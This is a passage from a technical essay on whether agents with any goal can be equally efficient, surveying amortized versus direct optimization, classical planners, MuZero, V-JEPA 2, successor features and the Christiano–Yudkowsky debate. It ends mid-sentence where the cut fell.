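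The bonus works because it contains information about how to reach the goal, which someone has to obtain. The most helpful Φ is the value of each state under the best policy, which value iteration calculates. An agent that wants only to open the lock can use Φ as a guide without valuing the intermediate stages for their own sake. But the guide is specific to the goal, so a Φ that measured progress towards opening the lock would be useless to an agent that wanted to keep it shut. An agent that has learned fast habits for one goal, as in amortized optimization, may therefore have little to guide it when it receives another.

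## What it costs a learning system to keep its objective separate

Most AI systems that learn rely on fast habits, because planning every decision from scratch takes too much computation. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls planning at the moment of decision direct optimization, as when a chess program searches possible continuations before each move. In amortized optimization, the system does the heavy computation during training and learns a function that maps situations directly to actions. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large cost by spreading it over many years.

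With enough computing power, a direct optimizer could play chess at any level of skill from the rules alone, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. But direct optimization struggles when there are huge numbers of possible actions, a lot of chance, or much that the agent can't see. Millidge says that people use both methods, acting on habit when a task is familiar and planning when it is new and they have the energy. He expects advanced AI to be mostly amortized with some planning added, though he is very unsure.

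A direct optimizer uses its objective whenever it acts, so a designer can change its goal by replacing the objective. An amortized policy may not have a separate objective that the designer could replace. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) defines a fully amortized model as one that produces its answers without access to the objective.

### When a habit pays for itself

Suppose planning takes a million operations per decision. Training a policy takes a trillion operations, and after that each decision takes only a thousand. Over N decisions, planning costs 10^6 × N operations and the policy costs 10^12 + 10^3 × N. These are equal when

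N = 10^12 / (10^6 − 10^3) ≈ 1,001,000

so the policy pays for itself after about a million decisions. A new objective means paying the trillion again.

| Decisions before the objective changes | Operations if the agent plans | Operations if it trains a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 100 million | 100 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

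In practice, the time saved per decision can be larger than in this example. Amos describes a network, trained on images of handwritten digits, that solves a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, whereas solving them equally well from scratch takes 8 seconds.

*World Action Planner* (2026) proves a related theorem about robots. A robot that plans with a world model does better than one that imitates experts when the number of tasks is large relative to the size of each task and the accuracy required. Imitation does better when there are few tasks and many possible states. The planner's advantage comes entirely from its ability to score the outcome of any task when it plans, so it depends on having a separate objective.

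These calculations measure the resources needed to change an agent's goal, but the orthogonality thesis is about the resources needed to have one. An agent that always wants clips only has to be trained once, and so does an agent that always wants trees. They could be equally efficient even if neither could take over the other's work.

The strong form would be in doubt if good habits were harder to learn for an agent that wanted something than for an agent hired to provide it. The feedback available depends on the goal, and is the same for both agents. When a factory counts its clips every hour, an agent can learn from the counts. An agent that cares how many clips there will be in a thousand years has to learn from substitutes, such as its reserves of steel, but so would an engineer hired to maximize that number.

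### What a specialist can leave out

Millidge also argued in 2023 that complete separation of objective, world model and planner is one end of a trade-off. A fully separated agent can switch goals easily, but it has to plan every decision and keep information irrelevant to its current goal. Its designers can reduce computation by training a policy for one goal, and reduce it further by limiting the world model to what matters for that goal. Both steps make the goal harder to change. Millidge connects this with the no-free-lunch theorems, since a specialist is faster because it relies on assumptions that fail elsewhere. He concludes that we shouldn't expect full separation by default or treat it as an ideal.

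For example, suppose a door leads to one of two workshops, only one of which has a greenhouse. If a clip agent could make five clips in either workshop, it can correctly value the door at five clips without learning which one is behind it. If its owner later asks for trees, it won't know whether the door leads to the greenhouse.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses the general problem that different worlds can give an agent the same values and the same best policy. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent's value estimates for a rich enough set of goals fit only one account of how the world works. In the example, adding a goal about trees would reveal which workshop was behind the door. The result agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which shows that a world model can be recovered from an agent that is competent at many goals. An agent trained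 only to make clips could become excellent at making them without knowing about the greenhouse.

Specializing in one goal can greatly reduce the memory an agent needs. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts matter for clips and ten others matter for trees. An agent that stores an entry for every combination of facts needs about a million entries to be ready for either goal, but only 1,024 if it specializes in one. If a clip specialist and a tree specialist have the same computing power, the clip agent will learn more about metal and the tree agent more about soil.

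Millidge's argument is therefore good evidence against an efficient, general agent whose goal anyone could replace without extra training or loss of performance. It doesn't show that wanting clips is a handicap, because specialization also helps the tree agent and would help a worker who expected to make clips for her whole career. But the argument makes the strong form harder to check. In the clips and trees example, both agents ran the same planner, so they clearly planned equally well. Two specialists may share almost nothing, so someone would have to measure how well each one does.

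### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, a 2017 program that plays chess, Go and shogi, combines planning with habit. It plans by using the rules of the game to search through possible continuations. A trained network picks out promising moves and estimates AlphaZero's chances of winning from each position, so the search doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game.

AlphaZero's game rules and search method could serve other goals, but its network's estimates are specific to winning. Suppose its owner wanted it to play a variant in which each player tries to get checkmated. Reversing the estimates wouldn't be enough, because they predict the result when both players are trying to win. The program would have to search without good estimates or train a new network.

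A network that doesn't search can rely only on what it learned in training. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a network that learned chess by copying moves. It reliably makes legal moves even in positions very unlike those in its training. But it only partly adapts its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows, and to Horde, in which one side has a crowd of pawns and no king. Programs that search play these variants better. Against human players online, however, the network is nearly as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. The aim of Chess960 is still checkmate, so that result shows more about how the network handles unfamiliar positions than about how it handles unfamiliar goals.

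MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, has to learn how its environment works. Its designers train its world model to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices, but not what the agent will observe, as Hamrick and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. The model can therefore ignore anything that doesn't affect the reward, like the clip agent that never learned about the greenhouse. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to predict observations, its model became slightly more accurate, but its behaviour stayed much the same.

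*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines how well MuZero's learned model evaluates unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for short sequences of actions with the actual rewards. For the pole, they checked all 256 sequences of eight actions. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the less accurate its model's predictions were. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

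He and colleagues had the agents plan without suggestions from their learned policies. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random continuations inside the model, so that success would depend on the model. Planning worked somewhat for the pole, but much less well than the same search with an exact simulator, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. Restoring the suggestions helped, partly because they kept the search to actions the model could predict.

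He et al. never changed the reward, so their evidence about new goals is indirect. But a new goal often calls for actions that the agent has rarely taken, and MuZero's model was least reliable for those actions. They also used simple environments without chance events, and they warn against applying their conclusions to systems that learn their models in other ways.

### Replacing the reward

Researchers often cite reuse as a reason for building world models. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), an agent that learns a policy from rewards has to start again when its task changes, but an agent with a world model can keep the model and change the reward. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, tested how far this is true.

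They began with DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and trains inside it. They changed the model so that it estimates a few named facts, such as the agent's coordinates, and computes the reward from those facts alone. To change the goal, a user writes a new rule for computing rewards from the facts and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The agents first learned to reach a spot in one room of a simulated building, or to push boxes onto certain squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. They then received a new goal, such as a spot in the opposite room, and had to plan for it without further training. Agents that had received the correct values of the named facts throughout their initial training succeeded 75.6% of the time. Those that had received them only in a few important places succeeded 69.6% of the time. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded 79.3% of the time,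 so errors in the learned models account for only a small part of the failures. Most of the other failures occurred on harder tasks, where the goal was too far away for a search of that size to find reliably.

Ordinary DreamerV3 did not adapt in any of the five environments when Tamassia and colleagues rewrote its old records with the new rewards and trained a new policy and reward predictor. When they also let its whole world model change, it succeeded only in the smallest environment. The altered system, which had received the named facts throughout its first training, learned a new policy inside its own world model and adapted quickly in all five.

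Keeping the objective separate didn't slow down the original learning either. With the extra information, the altered system mostly learned its first task faster than DreamerV3, and without it the two did about equally well. In these small worlds, separation seems to require very little extra computation. But it limits the goals a user can set. If the named facts are coordinates, a user can send the agent to any room but can't ask it to look for something red. Somebody also has to choose the facts in advance and supply their correct values, which would be much harder for a goal like human welfare.

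### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

Changing an agent's goal may take a lot of resources even if having the goal does not. Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky below Arbital's entry is more relevant to the strong form of the thesis, because it concerns agents that keep the same goal. Yudkowsky would accept 95% efficiency, while Christiano wanted efficiency to approach 100% as agents become more sophisticated.

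He suggests that an agent's goal has to shape its behaviour at some middle level of organization. A paperclip company, for example, can't tell its departments to do generic useful work and leave the head office to turn the results into paperclips. At some level, people have to know what the company makes. If agents are like this, those with more complicated goals have to do at least slightly more work, because more of their parts need information about the goal.

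Christiano imagines a system that uses 0.0000001% of its storage for its goal, which is one bit in a billion. If the goal takes 1,000 bits to describe, the system can hold one copy per trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. Any smaller part of the system has to work without a complete description of the goal. It could use a short reference, such as "whatever is written in the envelope over there". But if the reference is longer than the simplest possible goal, an agent with that simple goal still has a small advantage.

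Subgoals are a partial answer. The part of a clip maker that lays rails needs instructions for where the rails go, and these can be much shorter than a definition of a paperclip. Christiano's suggestion is more plausible for parts that have to make decisions nobody foresaw, such as whether to use up a rare metal to finish the rails sooner.

Christiano worried that pursuing goals about the world might use up a constant share of an agent's resources, which fits well with how learning systems work. Rewards usually reach a system as data, so training produces habits of getting certain data, and an agent with goals about the world might have to keep redirecting those habits. He thought a failure of orthogonality was much more likely to affect human values than paperclips as a goal.

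Yudkowsky asked whether an AI serving human values at 95% efficiency would be at much of a disadvantage. In Christiano's race between two projects, luck matters so much that the handicapped one still wins almost half the time. But he added that the handicap matters more if the luck averages out. If the race has 100 stages, with fresh luck in each, and progress multiplies from one stage to the next, the handicapped project wins only about 30% of the time. With 1,000 stages, it wins about 5%. Allowing for his other views, Christiano guessed that the overall loss might be tenths of a percent, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic.

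### Where beliefs end and values begin

Efficiency can only be compared in this way if each agent has a definite goal that stays the same as it learns. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't change with it. She also rejects the "diagonal" view that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. In her view, some parts of an agent change with intelligence without converging on a single goal.

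It can be hard to separate an agent's beliefs from its values when it maximizes expected utility. Suppose two agents can't find out whether they live in world A or world B. One thinks the worlds are equally likely but cares twice as much about what happens in A, while the other cares equally about both but thinks A is twice as likely. Since each agent multiplies probability by utility, both give A twice the weight of B and make the same choices. If further thought led one of them to change that weight, an observer couldn't tell whether its beliefs or its values had changed.

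Changes in an agent's concepts cause more trouble. Taylor points out that an agent has to translate its values when its ontology changes, and that the translated values differ from the original ones. The synthetic crystal that behaved partly like diamond is an example, because the agent's old goal didn't determine how much the crystal was worth.

This is a strong objection to the idea of an agent that becomes vastly more intelligent while its goal stays exactly the same. It is a weaker objection to the claim that very different goals are possible at every level of intelligence. A clip agent and a tree agent might revise their ideas of clips and trees many times without ever coming to want the same thing.

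### A penalty for narrow goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's point but argues that the changes move towards valuing intelligence itself, partly because a powerful agent needs extra computation to maintain a narrow goal. To keep wanting paperclips, the agent has to keep the concept of a paperclip coherent whenever its theories change, reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and keep translating between fundamental physics and pieces of bent wire. A rival that values intelligence and power directly would supposedly avoid much of this work. The essay doesn't estimate how much extra computation the narrow goal requires.

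A clip agent could reply that it values knowledge as a means and stores its conclusions. It works out once that better theories lead to more clips, trains itself to look for better theories, and follows that habit without thinking about clips again until the next review. This is amortized optimization in the service of a fixed goal. If each review takes R operations and the agent does W operations of other work between reviews, the share of its computing that it loses is

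R / (R + W)

An agent that does 19 operations of work for every operation of review loses 5% of its operations to review, which is within Yudkowsky's limit. Christiano's standard requires that share to shrink towards zero as the agent grows. That happens if the reviews stay the same size, but not if doubling the agent's computing also doubles the length of the reviews it needs.

The essay grants that a clip agent can do science "for now" without valuing it for its own sake, but argues that competition also tests whether an agent's motives survive repeated reflection and changes of theory. This objection has some merit, because habits can outlast their purpose. A chemist who took up research to earn a living may carry on long after she has enough money. The clip agent needs its reviews to prevent a similar change, so the penalty is probably not zero.

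But an agent that values intelligence for its own sake has similar burdens. As its theories change, it has to keep deciding what counts as intelligence, and one reader pointed out that there are endless ways to have more of it. It might spend centuries on a branch of mathematics that gives it no advantage over anyone, whereas the clip agent would have a reason to stop.

Another reader objected that the strong form is about what someone who deeply understands intelligence could build, and implies nothing about which goals will arise among competing agents. This objection answers the argument from selection but not the argument that some goals require more computation. If an agent that wants paperclips needs more computation than an equally productive agent hired to make them, the strong form is false even in a world without competitors.

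The essay also calls it contradictory for an agent to be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A third reader replied that the agent would notice but not care. People know that evolution produced their values, and they still care about their children.

Competition may not even favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay noted that ants thrive because they suit their surroundings, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might defeat very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

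The author names some observations that would count against the essay, such as capable models that keep their original training targets through major changes in their concepts, or narrow agents that regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments. Neither would measure the penalty directly. A direct test would give the same computing power to two agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants knowledge and receives some for each paperclip it makes, and compare how many paperclips they produce.

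## Systems that search at run time for whatever goal they are given

Engineers routinely give the same planning program many different goals. These programs work like the clips and trees example, but they have to finish in minutes or seconds, so they need shortcuts that suit whatever goal they receive.

### The goal as a line of input

A classical planner looks for a series of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, in a world where the result of every action is certain. The user describes each action by its conditions and effects, stated as facts such as having a coin.

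| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy wire | coin | wire | coin |
| Bend wire | wire | clip | wire |
| Buy seedling | coin | seedling | coin |
| Plant seedling | seedling | tree | seedling |
| Earn a coin | nothing | coin | nothing |

The rest of the input is two lines:

- Start: coin
- Goal: clip

The planner returns "buy wire, bend wire". If the user changes the last line to "Goal: tree", it returns "buy seedling, plant seedling". This requires no retraining and no change to the program or the list of actions.

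In larger problems, trying every series of actions would take far too long. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner called Fast-Forward, which estimates how far each state is from the goal. The estimate assumes that actions never make anything false, so a robot could spend its coin and still have it. This simplification is called delete relaxation.

1. List the facts that are true now. Here there is only the coin.
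2. Add everything that some action could make true, and remove nothing. The first round adds the wire and the seedling, and the second adds the clip and the tree.
3. Stop when the list contains the whole goal, and work backwards. The clip requires bending wire, which requires buying wire. The tree requires planting a seedling, which requires buying one.
4. Count the chosen actions. There are four.

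The shortest real plan takes five actions because the robot has to earn a second coin, but the estimate is still good enough to guide the search. If the goal is only a clip, the estimate is 1 after buying wire and 3 after buying a seedling. If the goal is a tree, the two estimates are reversed.

The agent that had to open a lock with 20 stages needed somebody to supply a bonus that measured its progress. Fast-Forward computes its own measure of progress from whatever goal it receives. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that this computation takes polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The goal can be given to the program as a plain list of facts. The planner code in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) loops over the facts in the goal and marks the actions needed for each one.

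The estimate can still be misleading. If the robot had one coin and no way to earn another, it could never have both a clip and a tree, but the estimate would still be four. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, looked for dead ends of this type in 30 standard domains and found none in 24 of them. A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of action, such as delivering packages by truck and plane. In 12 of those 24 domains, Fast-Forward's search would always finish in polynomial time if its estimates were as accurate as delete relaxation allows. Each problem in a domain has its own goal, so these guarantees cover every goal of the usual kind in those domains.

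This is better evidence for the strong form of the thesis than a slow search that accepts any goal, because here the shortcut accepts any goal too. But Hoffmann and Nebel developed Fast-Forward by watching how it did on eight benchmark domains, and they acknowledge that this biased the design towards those examples.

### How well planners do on unfamiliar problems

The International Planning Competition tests planners on problems that their builders haven't seen. In *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) report results for seven new domains. Each planner had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per problem. In the optimal track, a planner got a point only if it found a best possible plan. In the satisficing track, any plan counted, but worse plans earned only part of a point.

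| Domain | Ragnarok (optimal track) | Scorpion Maidu (satisficing track) | Hapori Epsdt (satisficing track) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a protein-like string | 8 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Escaping a changing labyrinth | 8 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Fitting quantum circuits to hardware | 13 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Robots that share battery charge | 14 | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| Robots that slide until they hit something | 17 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
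| Rubik's Cube | 10 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| Slitherlink, a logic puzzle | 7 | 6.0 | 0 |

Ragnarok won the optimal track with 77 points, and Scorpion Maidu shared first place in the satisficing track. But Scorpion Maidu scored nothing in the labyrinth. Hapori Epsdt did far better there than any other planner, though it finished near the bottom overall. Many of the best entries are portfolios, which run several planning methods and use whichever succeeds. They are popular because no single method is best everywhere, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

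Old methods can also remain the best for particular problems. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) used modern computers to run 29 planners, taken from 25 years of competitions, on 42 domains. The best overall, Levitron from 2023, solved 953 problems, while Fast-Forward, from 2000, solved 537. But System R, also from 2000, solved all 30 problems in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. In a satellite domain, a planner from 2002 solved roughly twice as many problems as recent ones.

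These differences don't show how much the goal matters, because domains differ in their actions as well as their goals. Slitherlink is a clearer case. Its goals require certain facts to be false, and very few planners could solve any of the problems as the organizers first wrote them. The planners did much better after a tool rewrote the goals without negation, much as someone might replace "the lamp is not on" with "the lamp is off". The problems were the same, so the difficulty came from how the goals were stated rather than from the goals themselves.

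A similar problem arose with Rubik's Cube, in which the effects of an action depend on the current state. Half of the 22 competitors in the optimal track handled such effects poorly or not at all, and several of them scored zero. Here the obstacle was how the actions were described, so these planners would have had trouble with any goal in that domain.

Classical planners also restrict the user to goals that describe a state to reach. The user can ask for a clip, or for a thousand clips, but has no direct way to express "as many clips as possible, forever". Numeric planners allow quantities such as fuel or money. In the numeric track of the International Planning Competition (2026), a goal could combine conditions such as "at least ten litres of fuel" with ordinary facts, and the organizers kept the domains secret until the evaluation so that entrants couldn't tune their programs to them.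 With either kind of planner, a person must still choose the facts and describe the actions correctly before the planner can work.

### Chess with a different way to win

As with AlphaZero, the designers of an ordinary chess program can change the aim of the game without changing the search. But the program's rule for judging unfinished positions, called the evaluation, may not suit the new aim.

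Fairy-Stockfish, a free program derived from the chess program Stockfish, plays many chess variants and reads the rules of new ones from a configuration file. According to Fairy-Stockfish's *Custom Variants*, users can load a new variant without recompiling the program. On the website PyChess, people write their own variants and test them by playing against Fairy-Stockfish.

In king of the hill, a player can win by moving the king to the centre of the board. Suppose White is a queen ahead, but Black's king can reach the centre on the next move. An evaluation that counts pieces would score the position as winning for White. A search that applies the new rule will find Black's win one move ahead. But if Black's king needs ten moves, the search may not go that deep, and the program has to rely on an evaluation made for a different game.

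Fairy-Stockfish has a hand-written evaluation that it can apply to unfamiliar chess variants. According to its *Playing strength*, the program usually plays at master level even in variants that are new to it, without any adaptation. It can also use a small neural network trained for a particular variant as its evaluation. With these networks, it plays the major regional forms of chess, such as Chinese and Japanese chess, at a superhuman level.

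So designers can keep the search, but they have to replace the learned evaluation to get the best play. Fairy-Stockfish has strong networks for king of the hill and for three-check, in which a player can win by giving check three times. For antichess, in which players try to lose all their pieces, the developers had to generalize the network's design as well as train it again, because the original type of network assumed that each side had one king to protect.

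The program loses strength without a suitable network, but exactly how much is hard to say because it depends on the variant. In ordinary chess, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that adding a network raised the program's rating by about 90 Elo points. On this scale for rating chess players, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of the available game points.

Flexibility also reduces performance. Because Fairy-Stockfish includes code for unusual pieces and rules, the version with a hand-written evaluation runs at less than half the speed of Stockfish in ordinary chess and is more than 100 Elo points weaker. The gap is smaller when a neural network does the evaluation. A program that only played antichess wouldn't have this disadvantage.

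### Plan, act once and plan again

Robots can't rely on a fixed plan, because their predictions are never perfect. Model predictive control deals with this by planning again after every action:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Consider possible series of actions for the next few steps.
3. Use the world model to predict where each series would lead, and score the result.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best series.
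5. Return to step 1.

Suppose a greenhouse is at 14 degrees and its owner wants it at 20. Each hour, the heater can stay off or add three degrees. The controller predicts the temperature at each of the next two hours and adds up how far each prediction is from 20 degrees.

| Plan | Predicted temperatures | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| On, on | 17, 20 | 3 |
| On, off | 17, 17 | 6 |
| Off, on | 14, 17 | 9 |
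| Off, off | 14, 14 | 12 |

The controller turns the heater on for one hour. But someone has left a door open, so the temperature reaches only 15 degrees. The controller now plans from 15 degrees instead of the 17 it predicted, and keeps the heater on. If the owner had asked for 14 degrees, the controller would have left the heater off, and the only change to it would have been the number it compares with its predictions.

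How many steps the controller looks ahead limits which goals it can pursue well. In the clips and trees example, the best plan was to improve the tools first and then make clips. A controller that looked only one step ahead would never improve its tools, because making clips always gives more clips immediately. Looking further ahead helps, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

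### A robot that plans towards a picture

An engineer can write the greenhouse's world model by hand, but a robot arm that handles cups and boxes needs a model that predicts what its camera will see. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a model mostly on videos.

They began with more than a million hours of internet video. A neural network called an encoder turned the video into representations, long lists of numbers that summarize its content. The researchers hid parts of each video and trained the system to predict the representations of the missing parts. The system could ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, because it didn't have to predict every pixel. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

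Video alone doesn't show what a robot's actions will do. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from the Droid dataset, in which people steered a Franka robot arm by remote control. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the earlier frames, the arm's position and its next movement. The training used no rewards, task descriptions or labels for success or failure.

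To give the robot a goal, a user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner then looks for actions that minimize

cost(*a*) = ‖P(*a*, *s*, *z*) − *g*‖₁

where *a* is a series of actions, *s* is the position of the arm, *z* is the representation of the current camera image, and *g* is the representation of the photograph. P is the model's prediction of what the camera will see afterwards. The bars mean that the planner takes the difference between each pair of numbers, ignores its sign, and adds the differences up. If the goal were (5, 2), an action with the predicted result (4, 2) would have a cost of 1, while one that led to (2, 3) would have a cost of 4.

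In the reported tests, the planner looked only one action ahead. It sampled 800 possible movements, kept the best, sampled again from the region around them, and did this ten times before moving the arm. Planning each action took 16 seconds on a single graphics card.

The researchers ran the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the Droid videos. They used the same trained networks in both laboratories and collected no new training data in either. They compared it with Octo, a system that learned to imitate recorded robot movements and can also take a photograph as its goal. Each system attempted each task ten times in each laboratory.

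| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The user gave V-JEPA 2-AC a new task by replacing the photograph, without retraining the encoder or the world model or changing the search. This is a much harder test than the clips and trees example, because the model had to learn how the world works from video.

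The success rates are rough, since each one rests on 20 attempts. For instance, the robot had a higher success rate for placing boxes than for grasping them, even though it has to grasp a box to place it. The failures that Assran and colleagues describe came from imprecise movements. To lift a cup, the arm put one finger inside and gripped the rim, which it sometimes missed. To lift a box, it had to open its gripper wide enough. In one test of reaching, the movement the model rated best was in the right direction but only about half as long as it should have been. Planning again after each action can correct an error like that, but it can't always correct a bad grasp.

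Assran and colleagues also tried the same planning method with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, even with a tenth as many samples. It reached the right position 80% of the time but never picked up and placed an object. That task took V-JEPA 2-AC up to 18 actions, or almost five minutes of planning, and would have taken Cosmos more than an hour. Both planners had the same goals and the same kind of search, so the difference came from their world models.

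For picking and placing, the users supplied three photographs showing, in order, the arm grasping the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system worked towards each for a fixed number of steps. People had therefore already done part of the planning by deciding the order of events. Assran and colleagues say that the system would have to plan further ahead to do without the intermediate pictures. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows quickly.

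The robot was also sensitive to the camera's position. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well for all the tasks. In many images the base of the arm was out of view, so the model had to infer which way the arm would move. This would make any goal that involved moving the arm harder to achieve.

Other limits depend on the goal. A photograph can show a cup on a shelf, but it can't express "as many cups as possible" or "a cup on the shelf by Friday". It also shows the arm, so the planner will try to match the arm's position whether or not the user cares about it. A goal about the exact position of each leaf on a tree might be out of reach, because the encoder can ignore unpredictable details. If it ignored the leaf positions, the planner would have nothing to compare, however long it searched. Pursuing that goal efficiently would require a different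 encoder, just as the antichess player needs a different network.

### LeCun's configurable cost

V-JEPA 2 is part of a larger programme. Yann LeCun, one of its authors, proposed a design for an intelligent agent in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The agent has a perception module, a world model, a short-term memory, and an actor that searches for actions with a low predicted cost. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task.

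The cost has two parts. The intrinsic cost is built in, and the agent can't change it by learning. It might penalize damage to the agent or a low battery. The other part, called the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything to the end. The configurator can change the weights of different parts of the cost, which makes the agent pursue different goals at different times.

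A designer could in principle write almost anything into the intrinsic cost, including a penalty for every piece of metal that isn't a paperclip, so the design itself restricts an agent's final goals very little. But the critic, like a chess program's learned evaluation, depends on the goal it was trained for. If the designer replaced the intrinsic cost, the world model could stay, while the critic would keep predicting the old costs until it learned the new ones.

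An agent whose configurator keeps changing its goals can work against itself. If it wanted to make paperclips in the morning and plant trees in the afternoon, it might melt down its spades for wire and then have nothing to dig with. The agent would need some lasting objective to decide when each temporary goal should apply. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

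V-JEPA 2-AC includes versions of only some of these modules. It has perception, a world model and a search for low-cost actions, but its cost is just the distance from a photograph, and its users choose the intermediate pictures, which would be the configurator's job. The robot experiments support LeCun's idea that an agent can learn about the world first and receive its goal later, but they don't yet test the configurator or the critic.

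### A penalty turned into a reward

Unlike the systems in these examples, the one described in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, was given a goal opposite to what its designers wanted. Their company used software that proposes molecules and scores them. The score rose if a molecule seemed likely to work as a drug, and fell if another model predicted that it would be toxic. For a security conference exercise, the researchers made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. Within hours, the software had proposed thousands of molecules that it rated as highly toxic, none of which the researchers made.

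The model that predicts toxicity didn't need retraining for this, because predicting harm is the same task whether the user wants to avoid it or cause it. But during a run, software of this type commonly adjusts the part that proposes molecules so that it suggests more like the ones that scored well. When it does, changing the objective starts a new round of learning as well as a new search.

Nobody tested the molecules, so we don't know how many were as toxic as predicted, and a search for extreme scores tends to pick out a predictor's mistakes. The software could also search only for properties that one of its models could score, so its range of goals was narrow. But within that range, what the company had learned about toxicity to protect patients was just as useful for finding toxic molecules.

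## Policies trained in advance for many objectives

The robot that Assran and colleagues tested couldn't start searching for an action until it received its goal. Amortized optimization can avoid this delay if the agent trains on many objectives in advance and its policy takes the objective as an extra input.

Horde, a 2011 design mentioned in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learned a separate value function for every goal. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues trained one network for all the goals. As *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) explains, the network takes the goal and the current state as input and estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. What it learns about reaching a clip bench can then help it reach the greenhouse next door.

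Designers of such a network have to choose the family of goals before training. Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that an agent trained to reach any spot in a maze can't then be given the goal of reaching the nearer of two spots, or of avoiding another spot on the way.

### Scoring stored policies on a new goal

Successor features allow a wider range of goals. The designers choose some features of the world, and the agent learns the total amount of each feature it can expect from following a given policy. A goal is a list of weights, one per feature, and a policy's score is the weighted sum of its totals.

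Suppose the features count clips made and trees planted, and a robot has stored two policies. On average, policy A makes 3 clips and plants 1 tree, and policy B makes 1 clip and plants 4 trees.

| Goal | Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| As many trees as possible | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Clips and trees equally | (1, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| As few clips as possible | (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 |

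The robot can score both policies on any of these goals with two multiplications per policy. But in the last row it picks B and makes a clip. A policy that never touched the wire would score 0, but the robot can't choose it because nobody trained one.

The planner can sometimes do better by choosing again at every step. For each possible action, it works out how much reward each stored policy would get after it, then takes the action with the highest reward. If policy B happens to lead past the wire, a robot whose goal is both clips and trees can switch to A there. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the guarantee that this combined policy does at least as well as every stored one. For the goal of few clips, this guarantees only −1.

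Goals also have to be weighted sums of the features. A bonus for making exactly ten clips isn't a weighted sum of clips and trees, and an agent that could be asked to reach any point in a room would need a feature for every point. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when a goal doesn't fit the features exactly. According to *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent should do well on a new task if it has seen a similar one before, but this gives little assurance for unusual goals.

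### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's method needs neither hand-picked features nor a list of goals. The agent first explores without any rewards and learns two functions. The forward function F describes where the agent will go, given its state *s*, its next action *a*, and a list of numbers *z* that identifies the policy it will follow afterwards. The backward function B describes how to get to a state. The agent trains them together so that the product F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · B(*s*′) approximates the time it will spend in state *s*′, with later steps counting for less, divided by how common *s*′ is in its records. (Strictly, B can also depend on the action taken in *s*′.)

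When someone supplies a reward function *r*, the agent uses it in two steps:

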